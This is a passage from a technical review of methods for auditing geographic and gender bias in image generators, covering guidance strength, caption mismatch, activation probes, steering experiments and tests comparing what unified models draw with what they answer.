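| 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 4 | 84% | 99% |

The generator's weights are the same in every row. An auditor who saw only the last row might report a strong stereotype and an excellent "understanding" of modernity, even though the network had learned only a mild association in both cases. Real samplers follow the formula only roughly, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

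In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how guidance strength affects the gender balance of generated faces, using 33 occupations and five guidance strengths. They split each departure from the target gender share into two parts. "Model bias" is the departure at a reference strength, and "guidance bias" is the change from that reference when the strength changes.

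In FLUX.2, a recent open generator, the share of women varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across strengths from 1 to 5. At the worst strength, the share was an average of 44.3 points away from 50%. Even if the full 15.9-point shift moved the share towards 50%, an average gap of at least 28 points would remain at every strength tested, including 1. The choice of strength has a large effect, but most of the skew in FLUX.2 has another source.

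In FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96% of cases for occupations held mostly by men, but in only 40% for those held mostly by women. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the prediction that ignores the prompt, which leans towards women, so subtracting it pushes the result towards men. When they shifted that prediction towards men, the difference between male and female amplification fell from 8.2 to 4.7 points. A generator's pictures of a country could likewise depend on the streets it draws when the prompt is empty.

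Auditors can account for guidance by testing several guidance strengths, if the service lets them change the setting. Rahman and colleagues reuse the same starting noise at each strength and report the largest departure from a target. Their conservative formula gives a margin of error of about 16 points for five strengths with 100 pictures each, which is as large as the average effect in FLUX.2. With 1,000 pictures each, the margin is about 5 points.

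### Prompts and training captions

A generator can also seem to exaggerate its training data because auditors' prompts are written differently from the captions in that data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of 62 occupations with training images whose captions named the same occupations. On average, the gender split was 12.57 percentage points further from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training images.

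The captions, however, often mentioned gender when it was unusual for the job. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic" is most like the captions that leave gender out, and these go mostly with pictures of men. Closer matches between captions and prompts reduced the apparent exaggeration:

| What the researchers compared | Average exaggeration |
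|---|---|
| Prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Prompts with captions that did not state gender | 8.66 points |
| Prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 points |
| Prompts with similar captions that did not state gender | 4.35 points |
| Training captions with themselves, reused as prompts | 0.68 points |

About two thirds of the original figure therefore came from comparing prompts with captions of a different kind. The 0.68 is slightly too low, because many of the reused captions stated a gender and the generator followed them. For captions that did not state a gender, the figure was 2.05. The pictures a user receives are equally skewed whichever comparison is used, but the choice affects how much of that skew an auditor should attribute to the generator exaggerating its data.

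Kim and colleagues later found that guidance also contributes to amplification. The two results are compatible, but their figures can't be added to explain total amplification because the studies used different generators and different measures. Seshadri and colleagues measured distance from the training data, while Kim and colleagues measured change across guidance strengths.

Caption habits may also affect the images generated for country names. A visitor might caption a photograph "Kenya", while a resident of Nairobi might name only the street. A prompt with the country's name would then draw mainly on visitors' pictures, even if the training data contained many pictures of ordinary streets. Differences in captions could also be one reason near-synonyms such as "an individual" and "a person" produced such different shares of women in Stable Diffusion's images.

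### The whole product as the thing to measure

The output of the whole system is the right thing to measure when studying harm to users. Someone who asks for people jogging and receives people in robes gets the same picture whether a rewriter, a selection step or the image model added the robes. Ye's main worry was that teachers might use Wenxin Yige's pictures in geography lessons, and pupils would see the finished pictures, not the image model's unguided output. An audit that removed the rewriter could miss the harm. Auditing the whole product also makes its owner responsible for the result and keeps the developers of its components from blaming one another.

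This defence works for claims about outputs, such as "this service, on these dates, drew most of its Indian cities as underdeveloped", but not for claims about what the image model believes about India, because the same model could produce different pictures with a different prompt rewriter or guidance strength. Attributing the belief to the whole product doesn't help much either, because part of a product's behaviour is a policy about what to show. OpenAI acknowledges that DALL·E 3's default mix of people may not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture", so a picture with that mix isn't evidence that the system represents any population as looking that way.

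Ye could not control the steps inside Wenxin Yige and reports no settings for them, including guidance strength. The service may have rewritten or translated the Chinese prompts, filtered out some pictures, or selected the best of several candidates. Ye also could not separate the effects of preference tuning from what the model had learned earlier. Any of these, or the guidance strength, could have affected the country percentages, and strong guidance could also have raised the classifiers' accuracy on the anchors. If Baidu's service worked like OpenAI's, which added the most detail to vague requests, Ye's short prompts were especially likely to be rewritten.

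Even without access to the service's internals, Ye could have repeated part of the study with long prompts, which leave a prompt rewriter less to add, and recorded how many requests the service refused. With an open generator, a researcher could also keep every picture and choose the guidance strength, but the results would apply to that generator and not to Wenxin Yige.

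## Evidence from inside the generator

With an open generator, a researcher can also train activation probes, which predict an attribute from the network's activations instead of from the finished picture. The researcher runs the generator many times, saves one layer's activations for each picture as a list *h*, and adds a label, such as how developed the street looks. A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum:

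predicted label = w · h + c.

The researcher fits the weights *w* and the constant *c* to some of the pictures and tests the probe on the rest.

Training a linear probe on the generator's activations tests internal representation more directly than classifying finished images does. The ResNet-50 that Ye trained has many layers with which to compute whether a street looks rich. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so a correct prediction depends more on what the generator has already computed. Probes can also show at which layer an attribute becomes easy to predict. Their weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can shift the activations along it to see how the picture changes.

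### Text encoder or image network?

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) probed an open generator whose text encoder comes from CLIP. The prompts were 1,000 single nouns, such as "bear", that people had rated from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, including "is it dangerous?" and "does it have corners?". The researchers made 50 pictures per noun and fitted a separate probe for each attribute at each layer of the text encoder, and at the middle and the output of the image network at each of its 50 steps.

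They used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared weights.

The second term keeps the weights small, so the probe depends less on chance patterns in the training data. Each probe was trained on 800 nouns and tested on 200 new ones, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about individual nouns, such as that bears are dangerous.

The researchers ran a permutation test on each probe, shuffling the ratings among the nouns 2,500 times. On the image network's final output, 99.74% of the probes were significant at the 5% level. This is very strong evidence that the output carries information about most of the attributes, though a significant probe can still be inaccurate. The result is weak evidence about the inside of the generator, because the final output is the picture in compressed form, and a classifier run on finished pictures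 could have shown much the same.

The average error was lowest at the last layer of the text encoder and significantly higher everywhere in the image network. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the text encoder supplies the meaning and the image network acts as a "visual decoder".

The study's design guarantees part of this result. Each rating belongs to a noun, so a sleeping cub and a charging grizzly get the same danger rating. The image network receives information about the noun only through the text encoder, so later stages cannot contain more information about the ratings than the encoder's output does. Those stages could still have made that information easier for a linear probe to read, but the results show that they did not.

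An attribute that an audit finds in a picture may come from the text encoder, with the image network only rendering it. If the encoder places "Kenya" close to "poor" because of the captions it learned from, the image network could draw poor streets without having learned anything about Kenya. Generators that share an encoder could also share the association.

### Attributes that the prompt leaves open

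The text encoder gives the image network the same embedding every time the prompt is "a photo of a person", yet some pictures show men and others women. The embedding can influence the proportions, but the starting noise and the image network determine whether a given picture shows a man or a woman.

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures from prompts that left an attribute open. They labelled the pictures with a classifier and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the generator's activations. The probes for gender did better after self-attention layers, which exchange information between parts of the picture, than after cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. The researchers suggest that self-attention combines chance details in the noise, such as a hint of lipstick and a hairstyle,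 into one consistent person.

Other studies also find that both the text encoder and the image network contribute. *LightFair* (2025) reports that the text encoder introduces bias and the image network amplifies it. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) reports that methods that correct only one component reduce imbalance but produce many more incoherent pictures. For cities, the encoder might account for most of the average difference between Kenya and Germany, but differences among the pictures of Kenya must arise in the image network.

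Zaleska and colleagues also compared a generator's activations when it drew an attribute by default and when it drew the attribute on request. For example, they compared pictures of women generated from "a photo of a person" with pictures generated from "a photo of a woman". Probes could tell the two sets of activations apart 71% of the time, against 50% by chance, and the figure ranged from 57% to 89% across eight attributes. So a generator can be in a measurably different state in the two cases, and a direction learned from anchor images of "economically developed cities" may not be the one that matters for pictures of Germany. That direction may still work for changing the pictures, since probes trained on either kind of prompt were about equally useful for changing the gender of the people drawn.

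### Control tasks

A successful probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

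| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes have similar accuracy, but the neural network probe could learn almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about what ELMo represents.

The same check would work for countries. Suppose a probe identifies rich countries from a generator's activations and is right for 95% of new pictures of the same 25 countries. The researcher then gives each country a random label and retrains the probe. If its accuracy is now 93%, its selectivity is 2 points, and it may only be identifying each country and applying a memorised label. This is quite likely because a linear probe on *d* activations can fit any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points in general position, and a layer has hundreds or thousands of activations.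 Testing the probe on countries that were absent from training would be more demanding.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make control tasks artificial. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The paper proposes comparing the information in the activations before and after a transformation instead. Belinkov reports that later work found the two approaches almost equivalent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

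### Information that the model does not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is available. Belinkov describes experiments that tested whether language models used such information, with conflicting results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations, which made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects on examples designed to test this. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from the activations and found that removing a property could make little difference even when it was easy to predict. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property never varied, making it useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it.

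A generator might likewise carry the information that Kenya is a low-income country through every layer without its affecting a single pixel.

This worry does not apply to output classifiers, because anything they detect in a finished picture is already in the output. The lesson of control tasks applies to them more strongly, because a ResNet-50 is far more flexible than the small neural network in the table. Belinkov's point that researchers have to choose the property in advance also applies. A classifier with only the labels "developed" and "underdeveloped" could not reveal that a generator groups cities mainly by climate.

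### Changing the activations

An intervention tests whether the generator uses what the probe found. The researcher keeps the prompt and the starting noise fixed and changes the activations during generation:

h′ = h + αs,

where *s* is the probe's direction scaled to length 1 and α is the strength of the change. If the direction stands for gender, the person's gender should change and the rest of the picture should stay the same. An equally large change in a random direction should not have that effect.

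Zaleska and colleagues did this for gender, age and race. They pushed each batch of pictures towards a group chosen at random, so the full set would be balanced if the directions worked. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. This is a network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of them non-zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. The entries in the list, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original activations. The researchers estimated which features most affected a classifier's probability for each group, and altered only those.

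Both teams measured how far the mix of people was from an even split. Zero means an even split, and the maximum is 0.71 for two groups, 0.82 for three and 0.87 for four.

| Attribute | Before | Sparse features (Shi and colleagues) | Self-attention (Zaleska and colleagues) | Cross-attention (Zaleska and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.085 | 0.365 |
| Age (3 groups) | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.273 | 0.612 |
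| Race (4 groups) | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.298 | 0.428 |

For a single prompt, 0.564 would mean a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.046 would mean a split of about 53 to 47. This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion uses these activations when it draws gender. Race was much harder to change with either method.

The evidence that nothing else changed is weaker. Pictures altered for gender had a similarity of about 0.85 to the originals on a CLIP-based scale where 1 means identical, though the intended change accounts for some of the difference. Shi and colleagues also found that a single feature could affect several attributes. One feature turned the head to the side, which influenced both apparent age and apparent gender because that pose is common in pictures of older men. Similarly, a supposed "development" feature could turn out to control the number of towers.

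The choice of layers matters less than the gender results suggest. In a larger generator, SDXL, Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 pictures of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering succeeded for 83% of the pictures when they used the 20 layers with the best probes, and for 51% when they used 20 random layers. Steering all 70 self-attention layers succeeded for 91% but damaged the images. The prompt sometimes produces Obama without steering, which may inflate all three figures.

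Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, came closest to finding a "development" feature. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder of PEA-Diffusion, a multilingual generator, and looked for features that responded to phrases naming a culture. Vision-language models then tried to match each generated picture to one of 15 languages or regions. Their accuracy was 35.6% with the generator unaltered and 7.7%, close to chance, after the researchers switched off the culture features. Switching off the same number of random features lowered accuracy only to 33.0%.

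That control is weak, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any moment and switching them off has no effect. A fairer control would switch off equally active features unrelated to culture. The prompts in this test also named the culture, so the features may represent only the wording of the prompt. The features did not overlap across the six cultures the team illustrates, which suggests that a generator might also use separate features for the wealth of different countries.

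Researchers can also copy activations from one picture's generation into another's. *FairFlow* (2026) did this one layer at a time in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, using pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race. A few layers had most of the influence. But the paper measures influence by how closely the whole picture approaches the other one, so a layer could also score highly by changing the background.

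The generator may represent an attribute even if a search of this kind finds no feature for it. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained features on the whole sequence of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that each feature could be tied to the step at which it acts. These features accounted for 47% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% for a version trained on the raw activations. An attribute with no matching feature could be represented in the variance left unexplained.

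### Describing activations in words

Probes and sparse autoencoders produce numbers that a person has to interpret. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the generator's activations while the picture was still forming. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the generator and trained on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generations. For the prompt "capital letter a", a question might be what colour the letter is.

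At step 6 of 28, this reader answered more accurately than a vision-language model that saw a preview of the picture decoded at the same step. It did poorly when given no activations or those from a different picture, so it was not guessing from the question alone.

To test whether the generator used the information, Yamamoto and colleagues made pairs of pictures from prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", with the same starting noise. They used the reader to rank 1,375 components of the generator by their effect on the attribute, then replaced the outputs of the top components with those from the other picture's generation. Replacing 4 components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, and replacing 32 changed it in 86%. Replacing the same numbers of random components changed it in 7.5% and 12.5% of cases.

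The researchers also trained small additions to the generator's weights until the reader output a desired answer, such as "pencil" for the medium of the picture. Under the strictest limit on how much the picture could change, this produced the desired attribute in 41% of cases, compared with 17% for Concept Sliders, an established method. Under the loosest limit, the rates were closer, at 81% and 76%. The study covers one generator, and the language model's judgments of the pictures had not been checked against people's.

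If this reader were asked whether a city is economically developed, its answer would be hard to interpret. The reader is built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, which has its own associations between market stalls, dirt roads and poverty. The activations might contain only the stalls and the roads, and the language model might supply the link to poverty. Replacing components, as with the doors, would be a better test.

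### A test for a "development" direction

*ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a later image model from Baidu's ERNIE family. Its weights are downloadable, so it could stand in for Wenxin Yige in this kind of test. Repeating the test on another developer's generator would be worthwhile.

The first step is to find a candidate direction. The researcher generates street views from many prompts that name no country, including Ye's anchor phrases and plain ones such as "a street in a city", and asks people to rate how developed each street looks. The researcher then trains linear probes to predict the ratings from activations in the text encoder and several layers of the image network. The probes are trained on ratings instead of the words in the prompt because pictures generated from the same prompt can differ.

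Some newer generators use language models as text encoders, which gives some reason to expect a direction there. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found that a linear model trained on the activations of open language models estimated county-level statistics such as unemployment more accurately than the models' written answers did. A few dozen labelled examples were enough. It is not known whether such information would carry over into a generator's pictures.

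Next, the researcher measures the position along the direction, s · h, for 100 pictures from each of Ye's 25 countries. The values should be higher for countries whose pictures look more developed and, within each country, for the pictures that look more developed. The comparison within countries is important because a direction that only separated Europe from Africa could pass the comparison between countries. Unrelated prompts are a further control. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) argues that if a probe for inflation showed real economic understanding, sentences about birds should not affect it any differently from random noise. Likewise, a development probe should not give a strong reading for a prompt about a goldfish.

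The researcher then moves every picture to the same position *m* along the direction, without changing the prompt or the starting noise:

h′ = h + (m − s · h)s.

Invented results might look like this:

| Change to the activations | German streets rated developed | Kenyan streets rated developed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Same position on the direction | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
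| Equally large changes in a random direction | 83% | 40% | 43 points |

Here, about three quarters of the gap between the two countries would depend on the direction. The raters should not know which pictures the researcher altered, and should also say which country each street seems to be in. If the altered Kenyan streets look German, the direction represents a place more than development.

If the direction changed the pictures for "economically developed cities" but not those for countries, the generator would be handling the word and the countries separately, and Ye's anchors would be a poor guide to how it treats countries. If changing the text encoder alone closed the gap, the image network would probably be rendering an association it received from the encoder. If no direction worked, the question would stay open, because development could be spread over many features or stored in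 a form that a linear probe misses.

Testing Ye's more specific claim, that Wenxin Yige summarises cities by continent, requires a second direction. The researcher could compare European and Asian countries with similar incomes, leaving Japan out, and use the difference between their average activations as a direction for region. Moving Japan's activations along it towards Europe should make the streets look more European. If their development ratings also moved towards the European average, region would be affecting how rich the generated streets look. If the architecture changed but the ratings did not, the continental pattern in the country percentages would need another explanation, such as income.

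## Comparing what a model draws with what it can recognise or answer

Someone who believed that Kenyan streets are mostly poor would draw them that way, say so when asked, and be surprised by a photograph of a smart Nairobi avenue. To look for this in AI models, researchers have tested whether a model that can draw something can also recognise it or answer questions about it.

### Drawing without understanding

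*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that generative models can produce expert-level work while understanding it less well than a person of equal skill would. If *g* is performance at generating and *u* is performance at understanding, the hypothesis for a task *t* is:

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is a gap large enough to matter. The researchers measured understanding with two kinds of test. In a selective test, a model picks the right output from several candidates. In an interrogative test, it answers questions about an output.

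For the selective test on pictures, the commercial generator Midjourney drew 100 prompts from each of four collections, and human raters judged whether the pictures matched. Versions of CLIP then chose which of two Midjourney pictures fitted a prompt better. The results for one large version, from the OpenCLIP project, were:

| Prompt collection | Midjourney drew it correctly | People chose correctly | OpenCLIP chose correctly | OpenCLIP, hard pairs only |
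|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 92.9% | 81.7% | 63.5% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 99.3% | 85.3% | 70.8% |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2% | 97.0% | 84.5% | 69.0% |
| DrawBench | 62.6% | 100% | 84.5% | 69.1% |

In a hard pair, the wrong picture came from the same prompt but contained a subtle mistake. In an easy pair, it came from a different prompt, and OpenCLIP was almost always right. Guessing would score 50% on either kind of pair. In the interrogative test, people answered 96% to 98% of questions about Midjourney's pictures correctly. The strongest version of BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, got 85% to 91% right, and Google's Bard got 56% to 74%.

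These figures cannot show that Midjourney failed to understand its own pictures, because the researchers tested recognition with other models. They did so because the strongest generators and the strongest recognisers were then different systems. They also assumed, without measuring how well people draw, that an average person could not match Midjourney's style. The language experiments are better evidence, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote answers and chose between answers. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at the first task but worse at the second.

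The ResNet-50's 93% in Ye's study does not measure Wenxin Yige's understanding, just as Bard's 56% does not measure Midjourney's.

### Using a generator as its own classifier

A diffusion model can take both halves of the test. In training, it receives a picture with noise added and a caption, and learns to predict the noise. To turn it into a classifier, researchers add known noise to a picture and run the prediction once for each candidate caption. The caption with the lowest error wins:

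error(c) = average over t and ε of w_t × ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖².

Here *ε* is the added noise, *t* is the noise level, *z_t* is the noisy picture in compressed form, and *ε_θ* is the network's prediction of the noise given the caption *c*. The weight *w_t* sets how much each noise level counts. If the picture shows a red car, the caption "a blue car" moves the prediction away from the true noise, which raises the error.

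This error is related to a bound on the probability that the caption would produce the picture, so the method approximates a choice between p(x) and q(x) from earlier sections. With an open generator, an auditor could score pictures of streets under "economically developed cities" and "economically underdeveloped cities" without training a ResNet-50. That would remove any quirks of the ResNet-50's training, but the score would still measure only which prompt fits better.

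*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion in this way on ten existing benchmarks. Most tasks involved telling apart captions that differed in objects, colours, positions or counts. CLIP usually did better, except on positions. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, draws such scenes best but averaged only 39%, compared with 43% for the older versions. Taken alone, that result would seem to support the paradox.

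The researchers suspected that the benchmark images were simply unfamiliar to the generators, and built a test called Self-Bench to check. Each generator made four pictures for every prompt in a set covering 80 kinds of object. Three people checked each picture, and only those that all three approved went into the "correct" set. The generator then had to pick out each picture's prompt from among false alternatives. For "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", the alternatives replaced "left of" with "right of", "above" and "below".

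The generators classified their own pictures well. Those that drew a type of scene more reliably also tended to classify it more accurately, with a correlation of 0.77. The generators were also more accurate on the approved pictures than on the full set, which includes failed drawings. This suggests that the content of the picture matters, because a generator that only detected some hidden trace of the original prompt should match failed drawings about as easily as good ones.

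The conditions in the title are substantial. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the requested positions correctly in 6 of 400 pictures, so its result on positions is based on only six images. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 113 correctly. However, its accuracy fell by roughly 33 to 40 percentage points on tasks with two objects, colours or positions when the pictures came from the other two generators, even though they showed the same kinds of scene.

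Much of the weakness on other images came from how the researchers read out the answer. When Jeong and colleagues used 5% of a benchmark to learn which noise levels to rely on, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's accuracy on one task, matching colours to shapes, rose from 63% to 98%. The generator's weights had not changed, so the information was already available and the 63% score was too low to reflect it.

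### What the built-in classifier responds to

A classifier made from the generator can still use shortcuts. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder, so that differences would come mainly from how each matches pictures to text.

| Test | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
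|---|---|---|
| Two fruits: gives the named fruit its own colour | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| Two fruits: gives it the other fruit's colour | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| Several objects: spots a false caption about the largest | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Several objects: spots a false caption about a smaller one | 58.5% | 76.8% |
| Names an object on its original background | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Names it after a change of background texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |

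In the fruit test, when shown a strawberry and a banana, for example, both models often preferred "a yellow strawberry" to "a red strawberry", though the diffusion classifier did so less often. Fathi and colleagues report that it also matched attributes to the right objects more often in every category, but their figures for materials and textures show the reverse, with 7.9% correct for the diffusion classifier and 25.9% for OpenCLIP.

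The classifier is weak on small objects because its formula adds up the error over the whole picture, so a large object or background can outweigh a small but decisive detail. In a street view, the sky and road surface fill much more of the frame than a broken window or a shop sign. An auditor who replaced Ye's ResNet-50 with the generator's own classifier would therefore still need the tests with altered skies and roads.

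### Facts taught in words and tested in pictures

Unified models both answer questions and draw, so researchers can test one model on the same fact in both ways. When a model draws something incorrectly, it may not know the fact, may be unable to draw the thing, or may know the fact in a form it doesn't use when drawing. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniSandbox, a set of tests designed to distinguish these causes.

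The researchers invented ten characters, so that they could not already be in any model's training data, and trained each model's language part on 40 written questions and answers per character. One character, Kaelorix, is a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. They continued only if the model could answer every question about a character's attributes in writing. Then they asked it to draw, for example, Kaelorix's favourite fruit. They also ran the test in reverse, describing the attributes and asking for a portrait of the matching character.

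| Model | From name to picture | From attributes to character |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen-Image | 13% | 0% |
| BAGEL | 10% | 0% |
| Janus-Pro | 3% | 5% |
| BAGEL, reasoning in writing first | 63% | 15% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of about 30 pictures in one direction and 20 in the other, so the ranking of the first four models means little. The jump from 10% to 63%, however, is much too large to be luck. BAGEL could answer the question in writing, and it could usually draw strawberries once it had written the word, so the failure was in going from the stored fact to a picture without writing the answer first.

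The reverse test is harder to interpret because the failures may come entirely from the language part of the model. Language models that have learned "A is B" often cannot recall "B is A", and written reasoning barely helped here.

A second group of tasks required reasoning instead of new facts. When the prompt gave the number of objects as a one-step calculation, such as 3 − 2 erasers, BAGEL drew the right number 7% of the time, and 60% when it reasoned in writing first. Niu and colleagues then trained it on its own correct pictures with the written reasoning removed. Its score without written reasoning rose to 29%, so the gap between what it can work out in writing and what it draws directly is at least partly due to training.

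If a unified model can answer a question correctly and then fail to draw the same fact, its pictures of Kenya are weak evidence about how it could answer questions about Kenya. It might draw only dirt roads but answer correctly that central Nairobi is full of office towers.

### Facts the model already had

Invented characters give good control, but a model may learn less deeply from a few dozen training examples than from years of web pages about a real place. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested existing knowledge with 646 questions that a model could answer in words or with an image. One item asks who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and the model can either name Gabriel García Márquez or draw him. An automatic judge marked the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

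For the questions on world knowledge, four of the eleven unified models scored as follows:

| Model | Correct in words | Correct as a picture | Correct in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 87.8% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6% | 62.6% | 59.2% |
| BAGEL | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% |

UniWorld-V1 shows that a large gap is not inevitable. In the other models, the gap could reflect missing knowledge or missing drawing skill. A model may be able to identify the novel's author but not draw him. Asking for a portrait of García Márquez by name would have distinguished these explanations, because a failure on that prompt could only reflect missing drawing skill.

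The last column can also be used to check whether pictures and words rely on the same knowledge. If they do, a model should draw much better on the questions it can answer. Gemini drew correctly for about 63% of the questions it answered correctly in words and about 62% of those it got wrong. However, it got only about one question in twenty wrong, so the second figure is based on few cases.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also combined the results into a gap score from 0 to 100, adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks. Across all four categories of question, the score ranged from 50.6 for GPT-Image-1 to 89.5 for OmniGen2. A gap can also be small because the model fails in both forms.

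Their training experiment is more informative about shared knowledge. They taught three open models false labels, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker, using about 100 items. Some models learned the labels only through questions about pictures, others only through drawing. Training on questions greatly changed the answers but hardly changed the drawings, and training on drawing did the opposite. When the facts were new to the models rather than altered, a little of the training carried over to the other task.

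So the experiment shows specifically that a unified model's written answers and pictures do not update together, at least for small edits of this kind. Someone who corrected the model's written answers about African cities could not assume that its pictures would change too.

### Agreement about a single scene

Knowledge of the world is not needed to check whether a model handles the same visible fact consistently. Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built XTC-Bench from 2,000 photographs, which they broke down into more than 31,000 small facts, such as the colour of a car or the position of a person relative to a bench. Each model answered questions about the photograph and, separately, drew the scene from a written description of the same facts. An automatic judge gave each fact a score between 0 and 1 for the answer (*u*) and for the drawing (*g*). Agreement is the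 average of

1 − |g − u|.

| Model | Drawing | Answering | Agreement | Agreement weighted by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.795 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.623 |
| BAGEL | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.675 | 0.569 |
| MMaDA | 0.265 | 0.380 | 0.630 | 0.144 |

MMaDA came third of nine on agreement while being among the worst at both tasks. The researchers describe this as consistent hallucination and introduced the weighted score to penalise it. But the agreement formula compares only the marks for the two tasks. If the car is red and a model answers "blue" and draws it green, both marks are 0 and the agreement is perfect. MMaDA could therefore have made the same mistake in both tasks or different ones, and only the same mistake would suggest a shared mistaken representation.

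Two unrelated abilities would also produce a good deal of agreement. If success at drawing a fact had nothing to do with success at answering about it, the expected agreement would be at least

GU + (1 − G)(1 − U),

where *G* and *U* are the average scores. That comes to about 0.60 for BAGEL, 0.56 for MMaDA and 0.64 for Gemini. The observed figures are only 0.06 to 0.07 higher. The averages cover slightly different sets of facts, so this is a rough calculation, but it suggests that most of the measured agreement needs no shared representation to explain it.

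XTC-Bench can identify a fact that a model recognises but does not draw, or the other way round. It does not show whether a failed drawing came from misreading the description or from poor drawing.

*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with newer models and gives no credit for agreement based on a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 98.3% of questions correctly, drew 88.1% of the same attributes correctly and did both for 86.9%. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 98.6%, 86.3% and 84.7%. Failures on simple scenes have thus become much rarer. But because both models answered nearly every question correctly, the combined figure mostly measures drawing accuracy. It is also again close to what we would expect if the two abilities were unrelated (0.983 × 0.881 = 0.866 for Gemini 3 Pro).

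### Four criteria for belief

None of these tests establishes what a model would need to have a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They wrote for systems that process statements rather than pictures, so each criterion needs some adaptation to apply to an image generator.

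Accuracy means that the representation should be right about many of the things the model has had the chance to learn. A belief can be false, but a state that was wrong about nearly everything would hardly count as the model's view of the subject. Comparing a generator's images with representative photographs would test this, and the rough match between Ye's ranking and national income is some evidence of accuracy.

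Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. A language model that gives a statement a probability of 0.8 should give its negation 0.2. Pictures have no obvious negation, but they do have parts and wholes. If the share of "developed" pictures for a country expressed a belief about its streets, it would have to be a weighted average of the shares for the places within it:

share for Kenya = w₁ × share for place 1 + w₂ × share for place 2 + …,

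with weights that add up to 1. An average always lies between its lowest and highest parts. Suppose that prompts naming Kenyan cities, towns and villages all gave shares of 50% or more, and the prompt naming only Kenya gave 35%. No choice of weights could reconcile the two. The test needs no information about the real Kenya, only a broad enough selection of places. FLUX's pictures for "USA", which looked like those for a few urban states, hint at this sort of incoherence, although weights based on population would also favour cities.

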